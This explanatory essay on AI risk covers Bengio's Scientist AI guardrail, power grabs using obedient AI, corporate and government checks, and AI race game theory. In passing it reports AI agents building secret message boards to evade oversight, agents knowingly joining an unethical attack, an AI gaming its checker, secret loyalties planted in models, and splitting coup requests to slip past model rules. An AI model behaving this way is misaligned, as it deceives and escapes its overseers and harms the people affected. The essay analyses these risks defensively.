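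Alignment methods are improving too. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents working as researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If this works on larger models, AI could speed up safety research as well as the development of more dangerous AI. But the agents could tell whether their methods worked because people had already defined each failure and how to measure it. Developers can't do that for failures they haven't anticipated. For example, OpenAI learned to look for secret message boards only after its agents had built one.

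Some researchers who worry a great deal about future AI consider current models low-risk. Hubinger is one of them, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter of September 2026, though he puts the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%. These judgements are compatible because today's models would probably fail if they tried to escape for good, and in ten years that may no longer be true. Other experts think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that opinions vary greatly on the likelihood of losing control of AI. The disagreement is about future abilities, behaviour and use, and present incidents give only indirect evidence about these.

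Evidence from 2026 suggests that temporary losses of control are likely to continue and that permanent loss of control over present models is unlikely. For superhuman AI, putting the probability of permanent loss at 1% or at 30% seems defensible. Either probability would justify looking for a better method than correcting each failure after it appears.

### An AI that only predicts

Bengio thinks he has such a method, which he calls Scientist AI. The original 2025 proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, distinguishes an AI that acts to achieve goals from one that explains events and estimates probabilities. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview, divides agency into intelligence, goals, and the means to act on the world. LawZero wants to increase the first while limiting the other two. Bengio compares the result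 to a weather model, which predicts rain without preferring it to sunshine.

Its training data differ from those of today's models. If a company writes that its new drug is safe, an ordinary language model learns to produce similar sentences. LawZero would record only that the company made the claim on a certain date. "The drug is safe" would be a separate statement, and the predictor would have to estimate its probability from all the evidence, including the company's reasons to lie. A user could then ask either what the company would say or what is probably true.

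The predictor learns from a fixed collection of past data to approximate the Bayesian average that Bengio also uses in his argument about dictators. Developers may not reward it for what happens after it gives an answer, even if the answer turns out to be accurate. This rule, called consequence invariance, matters because an AI rewarded for predictions that later prove accurate could make the world easier to predict. Bengio's extreme example is an AI that kills everyone, which would make human behaviour very predictable.

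A program around the predictor decides whether to release each answer. It asks the same predictor how likely a certain harm is if the answer goes out and if it does not, and compares the two:

ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] > α

Here p₁ is the probability of harm with the answer, p₀ is the probability without it, and α is a limit that people choose. If an answer would raise the probability from 1% to 3%, the left side is about 1.1, so a guardrail with α set at 1 would withhold it. The guardrail would also withhold an answer that raised the probability from one in a million to three in a million. People would therefore need different limits for different harms.

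### What the mathematics proves

In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a theorem about the chance that this training would accidentally produce a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all possible predictors that fit the data equally well. C is the most that training could increase that share. The theorem concerns harms that require many coordinated wrong answers, such as a long plan that the guardrail must approve at every step.

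Suppose a plan requires the predictor to miss the danger in 50 separate questions, and a flawed predictor has a one in ten chance of missing it in each. If the mistakes are independent, R is 10⁻⁵⁰. Even if training made dangerous predictors a billion billion times as common, the probability would be only 10⁻³².

But the mistakes might have a common cause. A predictor that had misunderstood one fact about computer networks might get all 50 questions wrong. If one predictor in a thousand had such a flaw and training made it 100 times as common, the bound would be 10%. Bengio and colleagues give reasons for expecting both numbers to be tiny, chiefly that nothing in the training rewards a predictor for causing harm. Sceptics should focus on those reasons, because the theorem doesn't show that the numbers are tiny.

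The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. These could matter a great deal with a superhuman AI, whose proposals might involve dangers that nobody has recorded. The July paper specifies what the relabelling of the data must achieve but doesn't give a finished procedure for it.

### From predictor to agent

Until recently, the main practical objection to Scientist AI was that companies want AI that can act, not just predict. Bengio answered in April 2026 that a program can turn a predictor into an agent. For each possible action, the program uses the predictor to estimate the probability that the action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. It then chooses an action with a high probability.

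This could bring back the original problem. An agent that searches through millions of actions might find a dangerous one that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe, much as the software-repairing AI might find cheats its checker missed. Bengio would use one neural network for both jobs and train it so that the agent does not exploit the guardrail's errors. The network would also estimate how reliable its answers are, and the guardrail would reject an action if its safety rating was too uncertain. He believes the same mathematics can protect such an agent, but the July paper does not extend its guarantee to agents. An agent doing new scientific work would also constantly face unfamiliar situations, so a cautious guardrail might often stop it when it was most useful.

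A company could first use the predictor to check an AI it already has. Bengio accepts that a checker as capable as the AI it checks would roughly double the computing cost, but he thinks one that specialises in predicting harm could be smaller. LawZero could also retrain an existing model to be more honest, which would be cheaper than training a new one but would lose the mathematical guarantee. Bengio hopes to show that small models can become more honest without becoming less capable, and then to persuade companies or governments to pay for a full-sized version.

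*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, questions whether a pure predictor would be safe or useful. It points out that a predictor asked how to cure cancer might answer with a plan that includes building an agent to do it. It also argues that science goes best when the investigator can seek out information. Bengio can answer the complaint about usefulness fairly well, because a predictor can estimate how much people would learn from each possible experiment, and people or a guarded agent can then run the best one. His defence against the dangerous plan is the guardrail, which has to detect that the agent would be harmful before anyone builds it.

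A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objects that any sufficiently powerful predictor will form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its picture of the world could work like persistent goals. Part of this objection applies to the 2026 design, because its predictor must consider how its answers will change events. For example, if voters trusted it completely, it could predict a win for either of two candidates, and either prediction would come true. Bengio proposes that the predictor estimate what would follow from announcing each prediction, and that the surrounding program choose between them by rules people can inspect.

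There is also a simpler argument for working on present models first. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, used invented figures to describe the reasoning of many safety researchers. Quick fixes that could lower the risk of disaster from 50% to 10% would achieve four times as much as a perfect method that removed the last 10 points. Bengio replied that people should do both, and that his approach would cost a fraction of what companies already spend. He is right about the cost of small trials. Quick fixes that work on today's models might also fail on a superhuman one, and then the perfect method would remove much more than 10 points of risk.

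### If the AI obeys

Bengio said in the same interview that a worldwide dictatorship is probably now more likely than loss of control, because he sees a technical way to avoid losing control. His theorem covers only harm that comes from hidden goals in the AI, so it doesn't protect against a person who deliberately uses an honest predictor to do harm.

Such a predictor would be very useful to a president planning a coup. He could ask which generals would refuse an illegal order and which judges would give in to threats, and the answers would be more reliable than those of officials who fear him. The guardrail would stop him only if its list of harms included the end of democracy and he could not change the list. Bengio says society should decide how much risk the guardrail accepts. But whoever holds the weights and runs the program around them can raise that limit or remove the guardrail.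 That person could also choose which of two self-fulfilling predictions about an election to announce.

The ruler would no longer need to fear that his own AI would displace him. Any resistance would have to come from people, such as the engineers who keep the system running, or from a court or foreign government powerful enough to stop him.

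## Would the controllers abuse their power, and what would stop them?

A ruler whose AI obeyed him perfectly might govern well. Some people think this is very unlikely, while others expect most such rulers to be at least tolerable. Either way, everyone else's welfare would depend on his character unless somebody could stop him.

### How bad could rule by a few be?

Pessimists argue that the people who most want power compete hardest for it, so the leaders of countries and AI companies are usually people who sought it. Once in charge, leaders hear less criticism, and they would hear even less from an AI trained to please them. They can also tell themselves that a rival would be worse, and a president could use that reasoning to justify cancelling an election. Some AI developers already reason this way about their rivals. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling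 with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that they keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

King Leopold II governed two countries at once. In Belgium he needed ministers to countersign his decisions and a parliament to pass laws. In the Congo, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, nobody could overrule him, and his agents took hostages and cut off hands to make people collect rubber. Historians' estimates of the dead run into the millions.

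But Leopold needed Congolese workers to get his rubber. A ruler whose machines did all the work would gain nothing from forced labour, and one nobody could overthrow would have less reason to terrorise people. Such a ruler could also afford to be generous. If AI made the world economy 100 times larger, he could keep 99% of it, and the remaining 1% would still equal the world's entire output today, roughly $14,000 a year per person. Most people feel more goodwill than malice towards strangers, so the optimists expect even a fairly selfish ruler to give that much away.

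He could afford it, but he would have one less reason to treat people well, because he wouldn't need them. In the nineteenth century, American settlers had little use for Native Americans' labour but wanted their land, and the government drove many of them off it. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either. In 2024, the rich countries in the OECD's aid committee gave 0.33% of their national income in official aid, less than half of the UN's target. And a ruler who fed everyone might still ban their religion or decide who could have children.

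The optimists also assume that the ruler is secure, but he would become secure only after defeating everyone who could threaten him. Until then, he would have the usual reasons for cruelty. If several rulers with powerful AI competed, each would have to choose between spending on citizens and on weapons.

The outcome would depend heavily on who the ruler was. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), studied 57 national leaders who died in office from accidents or natural causes. Because the timing of these deaths was close to random, any change in economic growth afterwards probably came from the change of leader. Leaders had the strongest effect on growth in autocracies.

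Suppose 5% of the likely candidates would be monstrous. With one ruler, the risk of a monstrous ruler is 5%. If five people ruled by majority vote, at least three would have to be monstrous to control the vote, and the chance of that is only about 0.1%. The real figure would be higher, because the same contest for power would have selected all five and one might use the AI to get rid of the others. Still, sharing power seems a better protection than looking for a trustworthy person. Rule by one person might be tolerable, but nobody could correct it if it weren't.

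### What leaders have done with power

Most leaders give up power when the rules require it. Mila Versteeg and colleagues, in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), examined presidents who had reached their term limits since 2000. About a third tried to stay in office. About a third of those attempts failed, usually because the public resisted and rarely because a court stopped them.

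Elected leaders who want more power usually take it gradually. *A third wave of autocratization is here* (Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg, 2019) found that this kind of erosion accounted for about 70% of the moves towards autocracy since the mid-1990s. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party won 53% of the vote in 2010 and two-thirds of the seats in parliament. It used this majority to vote through a new constitution, an increase in the size of the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, and a cut in judges' retirement age from 70 to 62. The lower retirement age let the government replace many senior judges at once.

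Vanessa Boese and colleagues calculated in *How democracies prevail* (2021) that only one in five democracies avoided breaking down once democratic erosion had begun. But Marina Nord and colleagues found in *When autocratization is reversed* (2025) that 73% of the moves towards autocracy in the past 30 years were later reversed. These recoveries relied on voters, strikers and officials who changed sides, and a ruler with enough loyal AI would not need any of these people.

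Coups are a gamble. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), counted 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. Plotters who fail often go to prison or die, so a calculating officer should try only if

chance of success × value of power > chance of failure × cost of failure

If a leader thinks failure would be three times as bad as success would be good, he needs a better than 75% chance of success to justify an attempt. A 50% chance would deter him, but an 80% chance with an AI's help would not. Some leaders may therefore have limited aims mainly because larger ones are too dangerous, so their past restraint is weak evidence of how they would behave with a superhuman AI.

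### What experiments show

The most famous experiment on power, the Stanford prison experiment, is unreliable. In 1971, Philip Zimbardo assigned 24 young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University, and ended the experiment after six days because some guards had become abusive. Thibault Le Texier later searched the archives and found that the experimenters had coached the guards on how to behave (*Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, 2019). When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a similar study with 15 men for the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

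Smaller experiments on power have also replicated poorly. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006) that people who had just written about a time when they had power over someone were worse at seeing another person's point of view. *Many Labs 3* (2016) repeated one of these experiments at 20 universities and found almost no effect. In 2010, Dana Carney and colleagues reported that 42 people differed in hormones and willingness to take risks after holding either expansive or cramped poses. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the test with 200 people in 2015 and found that those in expansive poses felt more powerful but did not differ from the others in hormones or risk-taking.

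Experiments that give people real money to control are more informative. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders divide money between themselves and their followers, and leaders could take more for themselves by reducing the group's total. Among 478 participants, leaders with more followers or more ways to divide the money did this more often. In a second experiment of 240 people, participants who had scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but power corrupted them too.

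Evidence from real politics supports this, though the effects are modest. *The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman et al., 2014) compared winners of Indian elections with runners-up and found that the winners' assets grew 3–5% a year faster. The idea that power attracts unusually bad people has less support. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay et al., 2019) combined 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic traits were only slightly more likely to become leaders.

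Together, these studies give little reason to think that power changes people's character, and better reason to think that ordinary people take more when nobody can stop them. None of the studies tested power close to what controlling a superhuman AI would give someone.

### Staff who refuse or resign

In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson told Gultasli that soldiers must refuse an illegal order and that officials can delay one whose legality is in doubt.

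In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, but enough legislators got in to vote 190–0 against it within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it said the quick vote was possible because citizens had resisted and soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Robots built to obey would not have held back, and would probably have kept the legislators out.

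AI companies' staff have protested mainly about loss of control. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, partly in response, according to Nolan. But the pressure had limits, and on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and two senior colleagues publicly supported some of his claims. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the same employees would notice, or oppose, an executive who was using AI to gain power for himself, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff used their strength to bring back Altman.

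In October, Bengio urged researchers who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) had already explained the decision to leave for METR and evaluate the companies' systems from outside.

But if the people most likely to refuse an order leave, the orders go to those who remain. Suppose an executive needs ten engineers to build a secret loyalty into a model, and 20% of his engineers would expose him. If he chooses at random, the chance that nobody does is

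0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

If half of the engineers who would expose him have resigned, only 11% of those who remain would expose him, and his chance of keeping the secret rises to 31%. In practice he would choose people he trusted, so both estimates of his chance are probably too low.

Researchers who leave can also slow a company down and bring inspectors knowledge of how the labs work. Leaving therefore makes the most sense for researchers who would be more useful as inspectors, and the least sense for someone who reviews security logs and could catch an executive misusing a model. Once AI can do the engineers' work, the executive no longer needs them, and his chance of succeeding rises to 100% unless the AI refuses or someone outside the company finds out.

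### Boards and charters

OpenAI had planned a restructuring that would end its non-profit parent's control over the business. It gave up that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the structure it adopted in October, the non-profit kept only about a quarter of the shares but could appoint and dismiss the directors, and a safety committee could halt the release of a model.

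The charter held largely because state officials had legal authority over a charity's assets. Directors alone might have given way, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him. Anthropic created a trust whose members own no shares in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent.

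A board may also fail to notice the most dangerous use of AI, since it can happen entirely inside the company. Stix and colleagues recommend a separate board to oversee internal use and a team to monitor it. They also recommend that companies give each employee only the access their work requires and tell government agencies what their internal systems can do. These measures would make it harder for one executive to use the best model secretly, provided he did not appoint the people monitoring him.

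### Rules written for the models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which it uses to train its models. The constitution forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation past tyrants needed. The constitution covers the company's mainline models but not some specialised ones, which someone plotting to seize power would probably prefer.

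Nobody has publicly reported a leader asking such a model to help with a coup, so there is no direct evidence of how well the rule works. The attack on Hugging Face is discouraging because many of OpenAI's agents recognised that joining it was unethical and then joined anyway. A plotter could also split the work into requests that don't look like part of a coup, such as asking one copy to study the army's command structure and another to draft emergency laws. Forethought therefore wants companies to keep logs and have people review a user's requests over many sessions.

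Whoever controls the training can remove the rule or train a model without it. To make this harder, Forethought proposes giving separate teams different stages of development and requiring several people's permission to use a model without safeguards. After training, the developer could also compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and store it in several places. This would reveal later tampering, but not a secret loyalty the model already had.

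### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes the disagreement that followed. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

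Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August 2026, a judge in San Francisco struck down one supply chain risk designation as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with the company. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model could shut down during a military operation.

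The government has a reasonable case, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a commander needs to know that his equipment will work. Yet "all lawful purposes" protects people only if someone other than the president can decide what is lawful before the AI acts. The law may also permit forms of surveillance that became practical only with AI.

Anthropic kept its limits, although it says the designation cost it billions of dollars. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon can continue removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. The Pentagon can also buy other companies' models. One company's refusal therefore keeps its own model out of these uses, but AI stays out of them only if every capable supplier refuses, and the designation gives the other suppliers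 a reason not to refuse.

### The White House, Congress and regulators

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House, promising internal controls and independent audits. Duball describes the result as self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The administration chose this approach deliberately. The vice president said at the time that it preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

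The companies have agreed that by the end of December each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by the same day. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

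The accord seems better suited to preventing loss of control than abuse of power. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor who checked only for unexpected access would miss an executive misusing an obedient model. Companies also hire their own auditors, who may want to be hired again. Forethought would give independent auditors access to the training data and the inside of the model, and preferably the training code, to search for secret loyalties.

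Congress could turn the promises into law. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws.

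The requirement to go to court would make a careless developer harder to stop, because hardly anyone could prove that a catastrophe was imminent before it began. But it would also prevent a president from blocking a company's model to punish the company for refusing him something, which is a realistic concern after the Pentagon dispute. Letting a court approve emergency orders within a few days, on weaker evidence, would preserve most of this protection and leave the public less exposed.

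The Federal Trade Commission already has binding powers. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the commission had demanded documents from both companies in a consumer protection inquiry. Neither company can withdraw from the inquiry, as it could from the accord. However, the commission is not fully independent of the president, who dismissed both of its Democratic members in March 2025. An inquiry into AI companies might therefore protect the public, or it might be used to pressure companies that had displeased him.

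Existing laws may apply to AI models that a company uses only internally. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts on AI in the United States and the European Union, and found that most could be interpreted this way. A regulator or court would still have to adopt that interpretation, and someone would have to tell them the model existed.

### Which checks one person could remove

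| Check | Could a company chief remove it alone? | Could a president remove it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who refuse | Only after AI can replace them | Only after AI can replace soldiers and officials |
| The company's board | Yes, if he holds most of the votes | No, though he can threaten the company |
| Rules trained into a model | Yes, if nobody else has to approve the training | Only in a project he controls |
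| Limits on military use | Usually, by agreeing to a new contract | No, but he can buy from another company |
| The White House accord | Yes, for his own company | Yes |
| Regulators | No | Partly, by replacing the people in charge |
| Courts and the legislature | No | Only if soldiers and officials stop obeying them |

A chief executive could remove most of his company's internal checks, so the public depends on outsiders to restrain him. A president could weaken several of the outside checks, but he still needs people to carry out his orders. A president and a chief executive working together would be the most dangerous combination, because each could remove checks on the other.

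Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends. It thinks the safeguards would still help, because some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. To remove a safeguard, a plotter would also have to do something suspicious, such as dismissing an auditor, while other people could still respond.

### AI that obeys the law over its superior

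Military AI systems could refuse illegal orders, even from the head of state. Forethought would also divide command so that no single person could direct enough of these systems to carry out a coup. Orders could pass through several officers or require approval from several senior officials, and judges might have a veto.

Law-abiding AI would be much less useful against the gradual erosion of democracy. Orbán's government changed the judges' retirement age by law, and a law-abiding AI would have helped enforce the change. Forethought therefore adds a separate rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests. This rule is harder to apply, because a new tax can be good policy and also hurt the opposition's supporters.

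The appeals court's worry about constrained models applies here too. An army can't wait for three signatures when a missile is approaching. It could require joint approval for any use of force inside the country but let commanders respond quickly to foreign attacks. A plotter might then invent a foreign attack, but he would have to deceive the AI as well as the public.

### Several suppliers

If one company builds all of an army's AI, one secret loyalty could compromise the whole army. Suppose the army buys equal numbers of robots from three companies, and each company independently has a 10% chance of having been compromised. The chance that all the robots are disloyal falls from 10% to 0.1%. But the chance that at least some of them are rises to

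1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

Buying robots from several suppliers therefore makes the army safer only if the loyal robots would stop the disloyal ones. If the loyal robots did nothing during a constitutional crisis, as in Davidson's example, one compromised supplier would be enough. The suppliers must also be independent, because three that used the same AI model to write their software could all pass the same loyalty on to their robots.

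The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic slightly weakened this safeguard by removing a supplier. It is also expensive, since an army would have to train people on several systems and might have to buy some that were not the best.

### Sharing access

Courts and opposition parties could resist a president more effectively if they had AI as good as his. Forethought recommends sharing some AI abilities more widely than others. Advice on political strategy should be widely available. Companies should give hacking ability first to people who protect critical systems. They should also let employees and auditors use AI that can do AI research, to look for secret loyalties in AI systems. AI that designs weapons should stay within government, where several bodies would oversee it.

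Giving the opposition access to a model, rather than publishing its weights, avoids giving everyone the means to make a virus. But whoever runs the model could cut off that access when the opposition most needed it, such as during a coup. Contracts could forbid this, and a court could order the company to restore access, but the coup might be over by then. It would be safer to give the legislature its own copy of the model and enough chips to run it.

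Outsiders also need to know what AI systems can do. Davidson points out that a company could improve its algorithms very quickly without building a new data centre, so outsiders would see nothing unusual. He wants developers to disclose much more about how they train and test their systems. Forethought also proposes that AI systems alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. A model that reported users too readily would expose private conversations and cause false alarms, so humans would have to check each report.

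These protections have to be in place before AI can make a coup much easier. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders should want them now, while they don't know who will have the strongest AI. A president who expects to have it himself has less reason to agree. But American presidents serve at most two terms, so most of them will spend more years under successors who control the AI than they spent controlling it themselves.

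## Could rivals stop racing and check each other?

Courts and auditors can sometimes restrain a president or a company chief, but no court has authority over two rival states. Each state will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same.

### How competition wears down caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team an ability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest score:

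score = c − s

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 in a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. If there are n teams and nobody knows any team's ability, including their own, the probability of disaster is

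1 − µ / (e × n)

or zero if µ is larger than e × n. They give similar formulas for teams that know more. The table applies these formulas with µ = 1, which means that a team gains as much by abandoning all precautions as by moving from the lowest ability to the highest.

| Probability of disaster | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
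| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, so does more information about the teams' abilities. When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader takes fewer precautions the closer the second team is. Today's companies are close to this situation, because anyone can compare their public models and the leading American models are usually only a few months apart.

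In the model behind this result, the teams learn about each other's abilities but not each other's precautions, and they have no way to agree that each will be careful as long as the other is. Inspectors could make such an agreement possible, so the result counts against inspections less than it seems to. The model does suggest that inspectors should report whether each side is keeping the rules and reveal as little as possible about who is ahead.

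### A worked example

A smaller game shows what inspections could add. Its numbers are illustrative. Two states are racing, and each values winning at 100, losing to a rival who keeps control of its AI at 20, and a catastrophe at 0. If both are careful, each wins half the time and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, so each can expect

0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 54

If only one of them rushes, it wins 90% of the time. Suppose a rushed AI causes a catastrophe 30% of the time. Rushing alone is then worth

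0.9 × 0.7 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 20 = 64.8

where the second part covers the races that the careful rival wins anyway. The table gives one state's expected result for each combination of choices, and repeats the calculation for a 50% risk from rushing.

| This state's choice | Rival is careful, 30% risk | Rival rushes, 30% risk | Rival is careful, 50% risk | Rival rushes, 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
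| Careful | 54 | 21.6 | 54 | 18 |
| Rushes | 64.8 | 42 | 46.8 | 30 |

At a 30% risk, rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both states therefore rush and get 42 each, although they would have got 54 each if both had been careful. At a 50% risk, a state that rushes against a careful rival gets only 46.8, so neither gains by abandoning a careful arrangement. But a state that expects its rival to rush should still rush, because it then gets 30 instead of 18. Mutual care holds only if each state trusts the other, which in this example means being at least 62.5% sure that its rival is being careful.

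If a rival is cautious, the incentive to rush disappears once the risk from rushing reaches about 42%, but if the rival rushes, the risk must reach about 79% before caution becomes the better choice.

### What would change the outcome

Each state acts on its own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. If one government thinks that rushing carries a 30% risk and the other thinks 50%, the first will rush, and the second will rush too once it realises that the first will. Evidence therefore has to convince both sides. A public disaster might do this, and so might a smaller incident that both governments investigate and explain in the same way.

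Even imperfect inspections can help when both states believe the lower figure. Suppose a state cheats by rushing, and inspectors have some chance of catching it early enough for its rival to start rushing too. The cheating state gets 42 if caught and 64.8 if not. It does better by not cheating once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 47%.

A ruler who places no value on a rival's victory is harder to restrain. He would stop wanting to rush alone only if the risk reached 50%, and at a 30% risk inspectors would have to catch him 64% of the time. This supports Bengio's idea of a treaty that forbids domination and shares AI's benefits. If the loser could rely on an outcome worth more than 50, a state would gain nothing by rushing alone, even at a 30% risk. Each state would still need to trust the other not to rush, because if one did, the other would do better to rush too.

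The example treats the two states as equal, but the United States is ahead of China. Suppose the leader wins 80% of careful races, which gives it an expected value of 75.6. Rushing carries a 30% risk, so even a certain win would be worth only 70, and the leader has no reason to rush first. The follower's expected value is 32.4 in a careful race, but it would rise to 44 if rushing alone made the race even. The leader would then rush too, raising its own expected value from 52 to 58.8. This supports Amodei's view that a lead allows caution, but only while the follower cannot catch up by rushing. It also suggests that inspectors should watch the follower at least as closely as the leader.

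The numbers also depend on whose interests they measure. A president who planned to use the AI against his opponents might value winning at 100, while most of his citizens would value it far lower. Citizens would then have more reason to want an agreement than the president who would negotiate it. Cooperation is also easier in a real contest because it has many stages, so a state that catches its rival cheating can often respond before anyone has won.

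### What the nuclear treaties show

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In June 1946, the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants. The authority would inspect every country, and no member of the Security Council could veto punishing a country that cheated. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

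The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, which meant disarming before they knew whether inspections worked. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the Americans were still armed. Neither side would take the first risk, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. A ban on superhuman AI that left American companies with the best models could fail in the same way.

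Later agreements succeeded by restricting less and covering only what each side could check. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, all of which they could detect from outside one another's territory. They left out underground tests because the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept at most three. Once they set that question aside, the final negotiations took about ten days.

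In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union were able to limit long-range missiles because each could count the other's launch sites by satellite. By 1987, they trusted inspections enough to let each other's officials watch missile factories, and they destroyed almost 2,700 missiles within four years.

A treaty without inspections can fail badly. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. But inspectors can miss cheating. Before 1991, nuclear inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared while Iraq worked on a bomb at other sites.

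The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has nevertheless worked better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty offered countries without the bomb access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. Many of those countries think the nuclear powers have broken that promise, so poorer states have reason to want early benefits from an AI treaty.

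These agreements can also lapse, and even good verification works only while governments want it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) concludes from this kind of history that a voluntary halt to dangerous AI work would fail, because armies want the abilities it would forbid and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The nuclear record supports the point about verification. But armies also gave up some nuclear-era weapons they wanted, including most missile defences under a 1972 treaty, once each side could check the other.

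### What inspectors could check

In the 2024 Aspen paper, Bengio wrote that there was no reliable way to verify compliance with an AI treaty. He thought that until someone developed the technology to do this, countries would not sign a treaty, or it would not prevent an arms race. He was most hopeful about checking hardware, because AI chips pass through a few bottlenecks before they reach anyone who could misuse them. Several kinds of checks could be used together.

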